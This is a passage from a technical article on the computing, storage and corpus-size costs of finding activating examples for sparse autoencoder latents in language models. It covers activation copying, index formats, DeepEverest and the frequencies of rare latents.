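Even with all this, each of the eight GPUs running Kimi K2 Thinking did less calculation per second than the A100 running Qwen3-4B. Kimi K2 Thinking uses about 32 billion parameters on each token, or 64 billion operations. At 14,000 tokens per second, that is about 110 trillion operations per second for each GPU, compared with 190 trillion for the A100. Goodfire doesn't say which GPUs it used or what took up the time. Communication between GPUs is one likely cause, since Qwen3-4B fits on a single GPU and needs none.

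Goodfire collected its activations to train a sparse autoencoder, so its rate doesn't include encoding, but it's still a useful guide to the subject model's share of the computation in a search. At that rate, one of the eight-GPU machines would process 10 million tokens in 12 minutes and 100 million in two hours.

The amount of computation the encoder adds depends on the size of the dictionary. Kimi's activations have 7,168 numbers, so a million latents would take about 14 billion operations per token, around a fifth of the model's own work. With 34 million latents, encoding would take about 490 billion, and the two hours would become roughly 17 if the GPUs ran the same number of operations per second. The encoder would take as much computation as the model at about 4.5 million latents. Kimi has 125 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but uses only about 3% of them on each token, so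 this figure is little more than twice Llama's.

### How much does copying slow the model down?

Goodfire doesn't report how fast its server ran without the copying. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, did measure this for several tools, including their own, DMI-Lib, the same tool that ProjectDMX tested. They had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, process 64 texts of 128 tokens in one pass and measured the extra time:

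| Method | Extra time |
|---|---|
| DMI-Lib, copying alongside the model | 1.4% |
| Built-in option in Hugging Face's library | 106% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114% |

Hugging Face's Transformers library is a common way to run open models. Hooks are short pieces of code that PyTorch, which the library runs on, calls when the model reaches a chosen layer. Both methods pause the model during the copying, which more than doubles the running time. DMI-Lib avoids nearly all of this delay with a design much like Goodfire's.

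A search at one layer should lose less than these figures suggest, because the test copied activations from every layer and the model's scores for every possible next token. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 8,192 bytes per token, or about 200 MB per second at 24,000 tokens per second. That is a small load for a connection that can carry tens of gigabytes per second. All 32 layers would produce 6.3 GB per second.

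With enough data, the connection out of the GPU becomes the limit, and careful scheduling no longer helps. When Yu and colleagues copied data from 325 places in a model, including the very large tables that record how tokens attend to one another, DMI-Lib made processing about seven to eight times slower and PyTorch hooks made it nine times slower. A search can avoid most of this traffic by running the encoder on the same GPU as the model and sending out only the latents that fire. If 60 latents fire on a token and each one's index and value take six bytes, the total is 360 bytes, less than a twentieth of the size of the activation they come from.

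vLLM, another widely used inference server, has had its own option for saving activations since version 0.18.0. As Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains, its developers built it to help train the small models that speed up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead. It saves activations only for the text given to the model and not for the text the model generates, which is all that a search needs. In ProjectDMX's test it processed 14,833 tokens per second, about 42% fewer than vLLM without copying. That figure leaves out the time for saving to disk, and Schmitt-Ulms notes that the supplied code for doing so still makes the server wait. The measurements also come from DMI's own developers, who have an interest in the result.

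Larger speed differences between tools have appeared in tests where the model was generating text. *vLLM-Lens* compares a plugin for vLLM with other tools at copying activations from one layer of OPT-30B, an older model from Meta, as it generated 1,000 answers. The plugin was about 20% slower than vLLM alone, but 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's library, 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of nnsight (a research library for inspecting models) and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The plugin's developers had tuned it on the computers used for the test. They report that an unreleased version of nnsight matched the plugin's speed on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four.

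Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, claims an even larger gain for Neuronpedia's current engine, which is also based on vLLM. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reportedly processes over 40 times as many tokens per second as Hugging Face's library. Some of the advantage in such comparisons comes from how vLLM handles generation, so a search, which generates nothing, may gain much less.

vLLM can record a sequence of GPU instructions once and then replay it, which saves the time needed to issue each instruction separately. This saving matters less in prefill, where each instruction starts a large calculation, than in generation, where each pass does so little calculation that issuing instructions can take up a noticeable share of the time. Ordinary hooks don't work with these recordings, so the code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026)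 turns the recordings off. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plugin that can copy activations with the recordings left on. Goodfire's team chose not to support the recordings because they needed only prefill.

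## What has to be stored, and how is it looked up?

What researchers save from the first run determines what they can do later without running the subject model again. They can save the activations, the latent values the encoder produces from them, or only the finished examples. The storage required ranges from a few gigabytes to hundreds of terabytes.

### Four things to keep

This section's example uses a corpus of 100 million tokens, the size of the one Anthropic searched, with one layer of the subject model and a dictionary of a million latents. Storing the text takes only 400 MB, since four bytes are enough to identify a token.

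Activations take far more. With $T$ tokens, $d$ numbers per activation and $b$ bytes per number, their size is

$$T \times d \times b$$

Saving one layer's activations from a model as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking takes 14,336 bytes per token (7,168 numbers at two bytes each), or 1.4 TB in total. Researchers can then apply any dictionary for that layer to the saved activations, including one trained later. They need to run the subject model again only for a different layer or new text.

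Saving every latent's value on every token would be wasteful. With $M$ latents there are $T \times M$ values, or 100 trillion, which take 200 TB at two bytes each. That is 140 times the size of the activations, because the encoder turns each activation vector of 7,168 numbers into a million latent values. If L0 is 50, only 5 billion of the values, or one in 20,000, are above zero.

Leaving out the zeros, as Delphi does, loses nothing. Each remaining entry has to record which latent fired, on which token and how strongly. At four bytes for each of these, an entry takes 12 bytes, and the list takes

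$$T \times \mathrm{L0} \times 12 = 60 \text{ GB}$$

McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 3 with between 16,000 and a million latents, and aimed for L0 values between 10 and 150. For 100 million tokens, the lists would take between 12 GB and 180 GB, depending on L0. The number of latents isn't in this formula, so a million-latent dictionary would need no more space than a 16,000-latent one with the same L0.

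A list of non-zero values takes less space than the full table only if units fire on fewer than one token in six, because a 12-byte list entry takes six times as much space as a two-byte table value. Bricken and colleagues' neurons were active 46% of the time, so a list of their non-zero values would take almost three times as much space as the full table.

The last option is to save only the finished examples. For 40 examples of 32 tokens per latent, with four bytes to identify each token and two for the latent's value on it, the size is

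$$M \times 40 \times 32 \times 6 = 7.7 \text{ GB}$$

Storing another 100 examples per latent for scoring would bring this to 27 GB. The total depends on the number of latents and doesn't grow with the corpus, so the list of non-zero values can take less space when the corpus is short. With an L0 of 50 and a million latents, the list is smaller than 40 stored examples per latent for any corpus below about 13 million tokens. At the 10 million tokens that EleutherAI recommends for Delphi, the list would take 6 GB.

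| What researchers keep | Formula (bytes) | Size here | What they can do later without the subject model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | $T \times d \times 2$ | 1.4 TB | Apply a new dictionary for the same layer |
| All latent values | $T \times M \times 2$ | 200 TB | Choose new examples for the same dictionary |
| Non-zero latent values | $T \times \mathrm{L0} \times 12$ | 60 GB | Choose new examples for the same dictionary |
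| Finished examples | $M \times 40 \times 32 \times 6$ | 7.7 GB | Display the examples, or write new labels from them |

The full table's one possible advantage is that it can show how close a latent came to firing, if researchers save the values before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. But they can get the same numbers by running the saved activations through the encoder again, which needs less than a hundredth of the storage.

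Keeping only the finished examples also makes scoring harder, because scoring requires texts on which the latent doesn't fire. A researcher could use other latents' examples, but couldn't look up whether the latent being scored fires on them too. The risk that it does is small for random text, since a latent that fires on one token in 20,000 will fire in about 0.16% of random 32-token texts. Texts chosen because they resemble the activating examples are much more likely to activate the latent, so checking them requires the list of non-zero values or another run of the model.

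Storing activations compares better when there are several dictionaries, because each dictionary needs its own list of non-zero values, but all the dictionaries for one layer can use the same activations. At 60 GB per list, the lists for 24 dictionaries would take up as much space as the activations.

### Can training data be used for the search?

Researchers have stored much more than the 1.4 TB of activations in this example, but they did so to train dictionaries, which generally requires far more text than searching for examples.

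Anthropic's team had 100 TB of training data while working on *Towards Monosemanticity*. The data held 100 billion activations of 1 KB each (512 numbers at two bytes per number). The model had only one layer and 512 neurons, so nearly all of the size came from the number of tokens.

Goodfire's activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking take about 33 TB after compression. At two bytes per number, they would take 43 TB uncompressed, so compression would have saved nearly a quarter of the space. With the same compression, 100 million tokens would take 1.1 TB.

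*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports saving about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations for the original Gemma Scope dictionaries, at four bytes per number. (A pebibyte is 13% more than a petabyte.) Activations for 8 billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes at each location in each layer of Gemma 2 9B, or about 12 PiB for three locations in each of 42 layers. The smaller Gemma 2 2B brought the total to 17 PiB. The rest came from longer training runs, a few layers of the 27B model and a reserve of spare tokens. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much.

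Finding examples in such data requires being able to trace each activation back to its token. Anthropic's team shuffled its data for training. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled theirs in buckets of about a million activations, so each bucket would mix tokens from about 4,000 texts of 256 tokens each.

Suppose the activation for "bridge" is stored in a shuffled bucket with no record of where it came from. We can still run the encoder on it and see that latent 2 fires with strength 4, but we can't tell that the word was "bridge" or recover the sentence around it. We can also still count how often each latent fires and find which latents never fire, because that doesn't require the text.

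Researchers can fix this by adding an eight-byte record of the text and position to each activation before shuffling. This adds less than 0.1% to a 14,336-byte activation. They could also save the order used for the shuffle so that a program can reverse it. In both cases a token's neighbours remain scattered, so displaying an example takes many separate reads.

Goodfire avoids the problem by saving each activation with its text and position, so a search could read the files from start to finish. The files cover 30 times as many tokens as Anthropic's search did, and reading them would take most of the search time. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 gibibyte per second to train one dictionary on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data. At 1 gibibyte per second, reading Goodfire's 33 TB would take eight and a half hours, and reading 1.4 TB would take 22 minutes.

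Another approach is to keep the activations in their original order on disk and randomise them only as a training program reads them. OSU NLP Group's *saev Sharded Activation File Protocol* describes a file format that allows this, for both image and language models. It arranges activations by text, then by layer, then by token. Because every activation has the same length, a program can calculate where any of them begins:

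$$\text{offset} = \big((eL + l)\,n + t\big) \times 4d$$

Here $e$ is the number of the text within the file, $L$ is the number of layers in the file, $l$ is the layer's position among them, $n$ is the number of tokens per text, and $t$ is the token's position in the text. $e$, $l$ and $t$ start at zero, and each of the $d$ numbers takes four bytes.

Suppose a file holds one layer, with 256 tokens per text and 1,024 numbers per activation. To find the activation for token 77 of text 4,812, the program multiplies 4,812 by 256, adds 77, and multiplies the result by 4,096, the size of one activation in bytes. It then reads 4,096 bytes starting at byte 5,046,063,104, about halfway through a file of the format's usual size. The activations for neighbouring tokens are stored next to it, so a window of 32 tokens takes one read of 131 KB.

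Even with this format, OSU NLP Group describes random access for displaying examples as slow. The program can calculate each example's address instead of searching for it, but the examples for one latent are still scattered across many files. Anthropic's Regroup pass solves this problem.

### From token order to latent order

The subject model processes text in order, so the encoder produces its values in the same order, listing which latents fired on each token. Labelling a latent requires the reverse, a list of the tokens on which that latent fired. The toy sentence "Neil crossed the bridge in fog" shows the difference, with strengths in brackets:

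| In token order | In latent order |
|---|---|
| Neil: latent 1 (6) | Latent 1: Neil (6) |
| crossed: latent 2 (1) | Latent 2: crossed (1), the (0.5), bridge (4) |
| the: latent 2 (0.5), latent 3 (2) | Latent 3: the (2), in (2) |
| bridge: latent 2 (4) | Latent 4: nothing |
| in: latent 3 (2) | |
| fog: nothing | |

Both columns contain the same six values, and for six tokens the order hardly matters. In the 100-million-token example, the average latent has 5,000 entries among 5 billion. A program has to read all 60 GB to find them if the file is sorted by token, whereas sorting by latent puts them together in one 60 KB block.

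Search engines have the same problem with words. A web page is a list of words, but someone who searches for "viaduct" wants a list of pages. A search engine therefore builds an inverted index, which lists the pages on which each word appears. The equivalent index for a dictionary lists the token positions at which each latent activates.

Delphi's cache works this way, but each file covers a large group of latents. The example in EleutherAI's documentation uses five files, so with a dictionary of 131,072 latents, each file would cover about 26,000. To label the first 100 latents, a program would read only one of the five files, pick out the entries it needs, and use the saved tokens to recover the text at those locations.

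A cache too large for memory can still be sorted by latent. As soon as the encoder produces an entry, the program writes it to the file for its group of latents. It sorts each file at the end. With 100 files, each would hold about 600 MB, which an ordinary computer can sort in memory.

Sorting also makes the list smaller. Once all the entries for latent 2 are together, the program can write the latent's number once instead of 5,000 times. This saves four bytes per entry and shrinks the list from 60 GB to 40 GB. The program can also record the gap since the latent last fired instead of the full position. The average gap is 20,000 tokens, which fits in two or three bytes.

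Researchers who use latents for text search have measured how small such indexes can be. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, represented each of about 8.8 million passages by one vector, put the vectors through a sparse autoencoder, and built an inverted index of the latents that fired:

| Index | Average entries per passage | Size | Bytes per entry (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
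| Words | 39 | 0.67 GB | 1.9 |
| Latents, smaller version | 23 | 0.57 GB | 2.8 |
| Latents, larger version | 65 | 1.27 GB | 2.2 |

The last column divides the size by the total number of entries. At two or three bytes per entry, the list for 100 million tokens would take between 10 and 15 GB instead of 60 GB. It would probably be somewhat larger, because a typical latent fires on a much smaller share of tokens than the latents in these indexes do of passages, so the gaps between entries are longer and need more bytes to record.

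Indexes of this kind also have lists of very different lengths. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on text-search models, with 16 latents firing on each token, and found that the latents' frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do. Under this law, the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Files that cover equal numbers of latents can therefore differ a lot in size. To keep file sizes similar, a program should put about the same number of entries in each file.

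An index for labelling has to contain more detail than one for search. Clavié and colleagues add up each latent's values over a whole document because they want to rank documents. The sum doesn't show which words activated the latent, and an explainer needs that information. Storing exact positions also makes it easy to look up several latents at once. To find sentences in which latents 2 and 3 both fire, a program can read their two lists and keep the positions that match or are close together.

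### Is it cheaper to store activations or compute them again?

For training, Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. If storage costs rise in proportion to time, recomputing would become cheaper only after the activations had sat unused for somewhere between 100 days and nearly three years. The estimate depends on the model and on the prices a company pays, and recomputing is more attractive if disk space is limited or the disks are slow. The estimate also assumes that the activations will be used again, which Lieberum and colleagues had good reason to expect because they trained dictionaries of seven different widths on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B alone.

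The same question came up for neurons before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets researchers pick any neuron, or group of neurons, in an image classifier and quickly see the images that activate it most strongly. The system can also find the images most similar to a given one according to those neurons. The two obvious ways to answer such queries are to save every neuron's value on every image in advance, or to save nothing and run the model on all the images each time someone asks.

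Saving every activation takes a lot of storage, and saving none makes queries slow. For 10,000 images and the classifier ResNet50, saving everything took 1.35 TB, or 135 MB per image. With nothing saved, a query about three neurons in a late layer took 121.6 seconds, of which running the model took 121.4. Adding three standard algorithms for finding the best matches left the time between 121.6 and 121.8 seconds. A better search could save at most the remaining 0.2 seconds, so any larger speedup required running the model on fewer images.

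The team also tested two compromises that store some layers and recompute the rest. One keeps the most recently queried layers. The other comes from MISTIQUE, a 2018 system for storing models' intermediate results, and chooses in advance the layers that save the most waiting time per gigabyte. MISTIQUE also rounds values to save space, which makes some answers less accurate. For latents, rounding might swap the 20th and 21st strongest examples, which would rarely matter for a label. But both compromises store whole layers, so answering a question about any other layer still requires running the model on every image.

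### How DeepEverest avoids running the model on every image

DeepEverest saves a rough ranking of the images for each neuron. It runs the model on all the images once, sorts them by the neuron's value, and cuts the sorted list into partitions of equal size. It then discards the values and keeps only the partition that each image belongs to, along with the highest and lowest value in each partition. With 64 partitions, the partition number takes six bits, where the original value took 32. (The system also keeps the exact values for a short list of each neuron's strongest images.)

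Suppose there are eight images, A to H, and a researcher wants the one with the highest sum over two neurons. The table shows the images in each partition, with the values that the system has discarded:

| Partition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | A (9), B (8) | E (6), F (5) |
| 1 | C (7), D (3) | C (4), D (3) |
| 2 | E (2), G (2) | A (1), G (1) |
| 3 (lowest) | F (1), H (0) | B (0), H (0) |

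The search goes as follows:

1. The system runs the model on the images in the top partition for each neuron, which are A, B, E and F. The best is A, with a sum of 9 + 1 = 10.
2. It works out how high the sum for any other image could be. The lowest values it has seen in the top partitions are 8 and 5, so another image could reach 13. That is more than 10, so the search continues.
3. It runs the model on the images in the next partitions, C and D. C has a sum of 11 and is now the best.
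4. The lowest values in the partitions processed so far are now 3 and 3, so no remaining image can exceed 6. The system stops and returns C.

The model never has to process G or H, and the answer is still certain to be correct. In general, if $m_i$ is the lowest value in the partitions processed so far for neuron $i$, the search for the $k$ best images can stop once

$$s_k \ge \mathrm{score}(m_1, m_2, \dots, m_g)$$

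where $s_k$ is the score of the $k$-th best image found so far and $g$ is the number of neurons. The rule works for any score that never falls when a neuron's value rises, as a sum does. For similarity questions, the system starts from the partition containing the chosen image and works outwards in both directions.

This is a version of the threshold algorithm, a method for combining several sorted lists. The original needs every value in advance, while DeepEverest computes them one partition at a time. This creates some extra work, because DeepEverest has to process a whole partition even if only one image in it matters. He et al. prove that the excess is at most two partitions per neuron.

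DeepEverest answered questions about ResNet50 up to 63 times as fast as running the model on every image, using less than 20% of the storage needed to save every activation. The gain shrinks as a question involves more neurons. In a test with VGG16, another image classifier, DeepEverest used 64 partitions to find the 20 images most similar to a given image, according to neurons in a late layer. The model had to process 159 of the 10,000 images for one neuron, 618 for three and 2,227 for ten. With more neurons, the images tend to have similar scores, so it takes longer to rule out the rest.

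### What carries over to sparse latents

DeepEverest runs the model on every image once to build its index, so it speeds up later queries but not that first pass. The first pass is most of the work needed for labelling, because it already produces the strongest examples for every latent. Querying a million latents separately, with each query running the subject model on one sixty-fourth of the corpus, would take the equivalent of more than 15,000 full passes.

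The partition index also suits neurons better than latents. Storing six bits for every pairing of 100 million tokens with a million latents would take 75 TB, 1,250 times as much as the list of non-zero values. Ranking texts of 256 tokens instead of single tokens would reduce this to about 290 GB, still nearly five times as much as the list. The index would also be less informative, because a latent that fires on one token in 20,000 is zero on almost every token. Dividing the tokens into 64 equal partitions would put all its firings in the top one, where they would make up only 0.3% of the tokens.

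The idea of keeping a small index and running the model only on the relevant texts does carry over. A researcher could save the positions and strengths of each latent's 40 top tokens, which at eight bytes per token takes 320 MB for a million latents. When someone opens a latent's page, the subject model processes the 40 texts again and the encoder computes the latent's values on the surrounding words. With texts of 256 tokens, that is 10,240 tokens, which one of Goodfire's eight-GPU machines can process in less than a second.

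This would work well for browsing, but doing it for all million latents would mean processing 10 billion tokens, 100 times the original corpus. Researchers who plan to label a whole dictionary should save the surrounding values, or all the non-zero ones, during the search.

DeepEverest can also delay the first pass for a layer until someone queries it. In one simulation with ResNet50, the queries gradually spread to new layers, and after 1,000 of them the system had used 11.3% of the storage needed to save everything. This could help with a model like Gemma 3 27B, where dictionaries cover every layer but a research project may need only a few. The benefit depends on people returning to the same layers. When the simulation chose a layer at random for each query, DeepEverest was slightly slower than the best alternative for the first 200 to 300 queries, because it kept building new indexes.

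## Why do rare latents need ever larger corpora?

A latent with firing rate $p$ will fire about $pT$ times in a corpus of $T$ tokens. To collect $k$ examples of it, researchers therefore need about

$$T = \frac{k}{p}$$

tokens, and each tenfold drop in the firing rate makes the corpus ten times longer.

If a latent activates on a given token with probability $p$, the chance that it activates on none of $T$ tokens is $(1-p)^T$, which is very close to $e^{-pT}$. This falls to 5% when $pT$ is about 3, so a 95% chance of at least one example takes about $3/p$ tokens. The last column of the table gives the time that one of Goodfire's eight-GPU machines, running Kimi K2 Thinking at 14,000 tokens per second, would need to process enough text for 40 examples.

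| Firing rate | Tokens for a 95% chance of one example | Tokens for 40 examples on average | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 million | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 400 million | 8 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 40 billion | 33 days |

These corpora give 40 examples on average, so nearly half of the latents with that firing rate would get fewer. For 95% of them to reach 40, the corpus must contain about $51/p$ tokens. If each latent also needs another 100 examples for scoring, as in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, a latent that fires on 1 in 10 million tokens needs a corpus of 1.4 billion tokens.

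The same formula gives the firing rate of the rarest latent for which a search can find enough examples. A corpus of 2.1 million tokens, the size Neuronpedia used for several Qwen models, contains 40 examples of a latent only if the latent fires at least once in about 52,000 tokens. The limit is one in 250,000 for the 10 million tokens in Delphi's example command, and one in 2.5 million for Anthropic's 100 million.

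### Firings that come in clusters

Firings often cluster in real text, although everything above assumes that they are spread evenly through the corpus. Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual countries, and many of these latents fire on descriptions of the country as well as on its name. The Rwanda latent might fire fifty times in one article about Rwanda and then not at all in the next ten thousand articles.

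If a latent fires $c$ times, on average, in each document that activates it, the corpus contains about $pT/c$ such documents. We need about $3c/p$ tokens for a 95% chance of finding one, and $ck/p$ tokens on average to find $k$ examples from different documents.

A latent that fires on one token in 10 million should fire 40 times in 400 million tokens. If it fires 20 times in each document where it appears, those 40 firings would come from only two documents on average, and there is a 14% chance that the corpus has no such document. If there were two and both were about Rwanda's coffee exports, the explainer could reasonably label the latent "coffee exports". Forty examples from 40 different documents would take 8 billion tokens.

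Taking short pieces from many documents helps a little. Ten million tokens could be 1,000 documents of 10,000 tokens each or about 39,000 pieces of 256 tokens, each from a different document. The short pieces give a rare topic many more chances to appear in the same number of tokens.

### How the corpus grows with the dictionary

The mean firing rate in a dictionary of $M$ latents is $\mathrm{L0}/M$. Putting this into the formula gives

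$$T = \frac{kM}{\mathrm{L0}}$$

Counting firings gives the same result. A corpus of $T$ tokens produces $T \times \mathrm{L0}$ firings, and collecting $k$ examples for each of $M$ latents requires $kM$ firings.

L0 doesn't have to rise when a dictionary gets larger. It was below 300 in all three of Templeton's dictionaries, from 1 million latents to 34 million. With L0 and $k$ fixed, the corpus has to grow in proportion to $M$. The encoder also needs $2dM$ operations for each token, so its total work is

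$$2dM \times \frac{kM}{\mathrm{L0}} = \frac{2dk}{\mathrm{L0}}\,M^2$$

The largest of Templeton's dictionaries has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, so it needs 32 times as much text to give the same average number of examples per latent. Running the subject model on that text takes 32 times as much computation, and running the encoder takes 1,024 times as much.

Finding examples can take a lot of text because most latents fire much less often than average. At an L0 of 300, a dictionary of 34 million latents averages 40 examples per latent after only 4.5 million tokens, less than half of what Delphi's example command processes. If every latent fired at the average rate, most existing searches of single dictionaries would be about long enough.

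### Why the typical latent is rarer than the average

Some latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) lists seven of these, in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of 16,384 latents, that each raise or lower the model's scores for words beginning with a particular letter, such as R or M. Their firing rates add up to 0.99, so together they produce about one firing per token. If L0 is 50, these seven latents account for 2% of all firings but only 0.04% of the dictionary.

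Better training probably won't get rid of dense latents. When Sun and colleagues removed these latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new dictionary, almost no dense latents appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. This suggests that the subject model itself keeps some information active on a large share of tokens, and the dictionary has to represent it.

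Further down the ranking, firing rates fall off steadily. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by firing rate. Between the 100th latent and the 10,000th, the rate was roughly proportional to the rank raised to the power −0.74 in the dictionary with 16,000 latents, and −0.57 in the one with 32,000. The 10,000th latent therefore fired about one thirtieth as often as the 100th in the smaller dictionary, and one fourteenth as often in the larger. Under Zipf's law, it would fire one hundredth as often. Clavié and colleagues similarly found a few very common latents at the top of their ranking, followed by a curve less steep than the one for words.

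These slopes leave out the rarest latents, which matter most here. Gao and colleagues plotted the firing rates of whole dictionaries and found that the logarithms of the rates roughly follow a bell curve. They also found that the peak moves to lower rates as the number of latents rises with L0 fixed, so the typical latent's firing rate falls along with the mean.

When logarithms follow a bell curve, a few very large values pull the mean well above the median. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the firing rate, then

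$$\frac{\text{median}}{\text{mean}} = e^{-\sigma^2/2}$$

As an illustration, suppose one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, so $\sigma$ is 2.3. The median latent then fires only one fourteenth as often as the mean. For a million latents with an L0 of 50, this gives:

| Latent | Firing rate | Tokens for 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One that fires at the mean rate | 1 in 20,000 | 0.8 million |
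| The median latent | 1 in 280,000 | 11 million |
| One rarer than 84% of the others | 1 in 2.8 million | 110 million |
| One rarer than 98% of the others | 1 in 28 million | 1.1 billion |

Finding enough examples for half the dictionary takes more than ten times the 0.8 million tokens given by the formula based on the mean. Going from half of the latents to 98% takes a further hundredfold increase. A narrower spread of firing rates would make these gaps smaller. The rarest part of the real distribution is also hard to measure, because those latents fire so seldom. Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens, in which a latent with a rate of 1 in 10 million would fire once or twice.

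### What the extra latents respond to

A larger dictionary uses some of its extra latents to divide common things more finely. A latent for San Francisco in Templeton's 1-million-latent dictionary corresponds to two latents in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. If the eleven divided the original latent's firings equally, each would fire one eleventh as often.

Other latents respond to things that the smaller dictionary has no latent for. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries but found nothing comparable nearby in the smallest.

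As a dictionary grows, its new latents should be rarer than its old ones, because a latent can only improve the reconstruction of tokens where the thing it represents occurs. In the simplest model that Michaud and colleagues consider, where everything the subject model represents is either present or absent, a dictionary with $N$ latents does best by covering the $N$ most frequent things. The next latent then covers the next most frequent thing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which provides artificial data for testing autoencoders, also gives its features Zipf-like frequencies by default, and warns that very rare features are difficult to learn.

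Templeton and colleagues checked this on Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods) and kept to ones that a single unambiguous word could express. For each concept, they did the following:

1. They gave the model a short prompt that named the concept, and found the five latents that fired most strongly on the final token.
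2. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write a label for each of the five from its activating examples.
3. A person judged whether any of the labels specifically picked out the concept.

They then compared the results with how often each word appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer words, and the cut-off was about the same in all four categories. A dictionary was more than 50% likely to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

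The table shows this alongside the shares of dead latents. The last two columns are calculated from the number of live latents, assuming the cut-off is exactly one divided by that number.

| Latents | Dead | Live | Word frequency at the cut-off | Tokens for 40 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 40 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 110 million |
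| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 480 million |

Anthropic's 100-million-token search would contain about eight mentions of a word at the largest dictionary's cut-off frequency. Templeton and colleagues extend the pattern and expect that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would get its own latent only in a dictionary with around a billion live latents. Finding 40 mentions of that concept would take 40 billion tokens.

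A word's frequency only approximates its latent's firing rate. A latent for a city may fire more often than the city's name appears, because it may also fire on descriptions of the city, on its name in other languages, or weakly on neighbouring cities. The word counts have errors too, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. The experiment also relied on labels, so it could have missed latents with too few good examples for the explainer to identify. But these errors can't easily explain why the same pattern appears across four categories and three dictionaries.

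The experiment also suggests that even 34 million latents weren't enough. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Covering the rest would require more live latents and a longer search for activating examples.

Michaud and colleagues raise another possibility, that some of what a model represents varies continuously, like a position on a circle, instead of being present or absent. A dictionary can cover such a circle with four latents that fire on wide arcs or 24 that fire on narrow ones. If narrower arcs keep improving the reconstruction, training may keep adding latents to the circle and leave rarer things without latents. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million distinct features. They don't know whether this happens in real language models. When they let the intensity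 of their artificial features vary, which they consider more realistic, the dictionaries stopped adding latents early. Whether or not training stops early, a latent on a narrow arc is rarer than one on a wide arc because it fires on fewer tokens.

### Rare or dead?

Templeton's test for dead latents used a sample of 10 million tokens. A working latent with a firing rate of 1 in 10 million would be expected to fire once in that sample, and the chance that it doesn't fire at all is

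$$\left(1 - 10^{-7}\right)^{10^7} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

For a latent that fires at a rate of 1 in 100 million, the chance of failing the test rises to 90%. Clustered activations make the test even less reliable. If the first latent fires five times in each document that activates it, its chance of failing rises from 37% to 82%.

The cut-off for the 34-million dictionary, about 1 in 12 million, is in this range. A latent that fired once each time a word of that frequency appeared would fail the test 43% of the time. Some of the 22 million latents that failed the test are therefore probably rare rather than dead.

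But rarity is unlikely to explain most of these dead latents. Gao and colleagues used the same 10-million-token test on their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 and counted only 7% as dead, which left about 15 million live latents. That is more than Templeton and colleagues got from a dictionary twice the size, though the comparison isn't exact because the subject models differ. Templeton and colleagues also expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents.

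*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces high rates of dead latents to activations in which some numbers have a large average compared with how much they vary, so every input carries nearly the same offset. This cause is unrelated to how often a concept appears. The same type of autoencoder, with the same settings, had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

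For example, in the toy dictionary, latent 2 fires with strength 4 on "bridge", and its weight for the third number in the activation is −1. If that number were 20 higher on every token, the result for "bridge" would be −16, and ReLU would set it to zero. The latent would then be dead, and would not fire however often "bridge" appeared in the corpus.

Low variety in the activations has a similar effect. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) examines dictionaries trained on the output of attention, the step in which a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. This output varies along relatively few directions. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, 85% of the latents were dead in a dictionary of 16,384, 90% in one of 32,768, and 94% in one of 65,536, so four times as many latents produced only about 1.6 times as many live ones. On average, a live latent fires on a fraction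 of tokens equal to L0 divided by the number of live latents, so the corpus has to grow only in proportion to that number.

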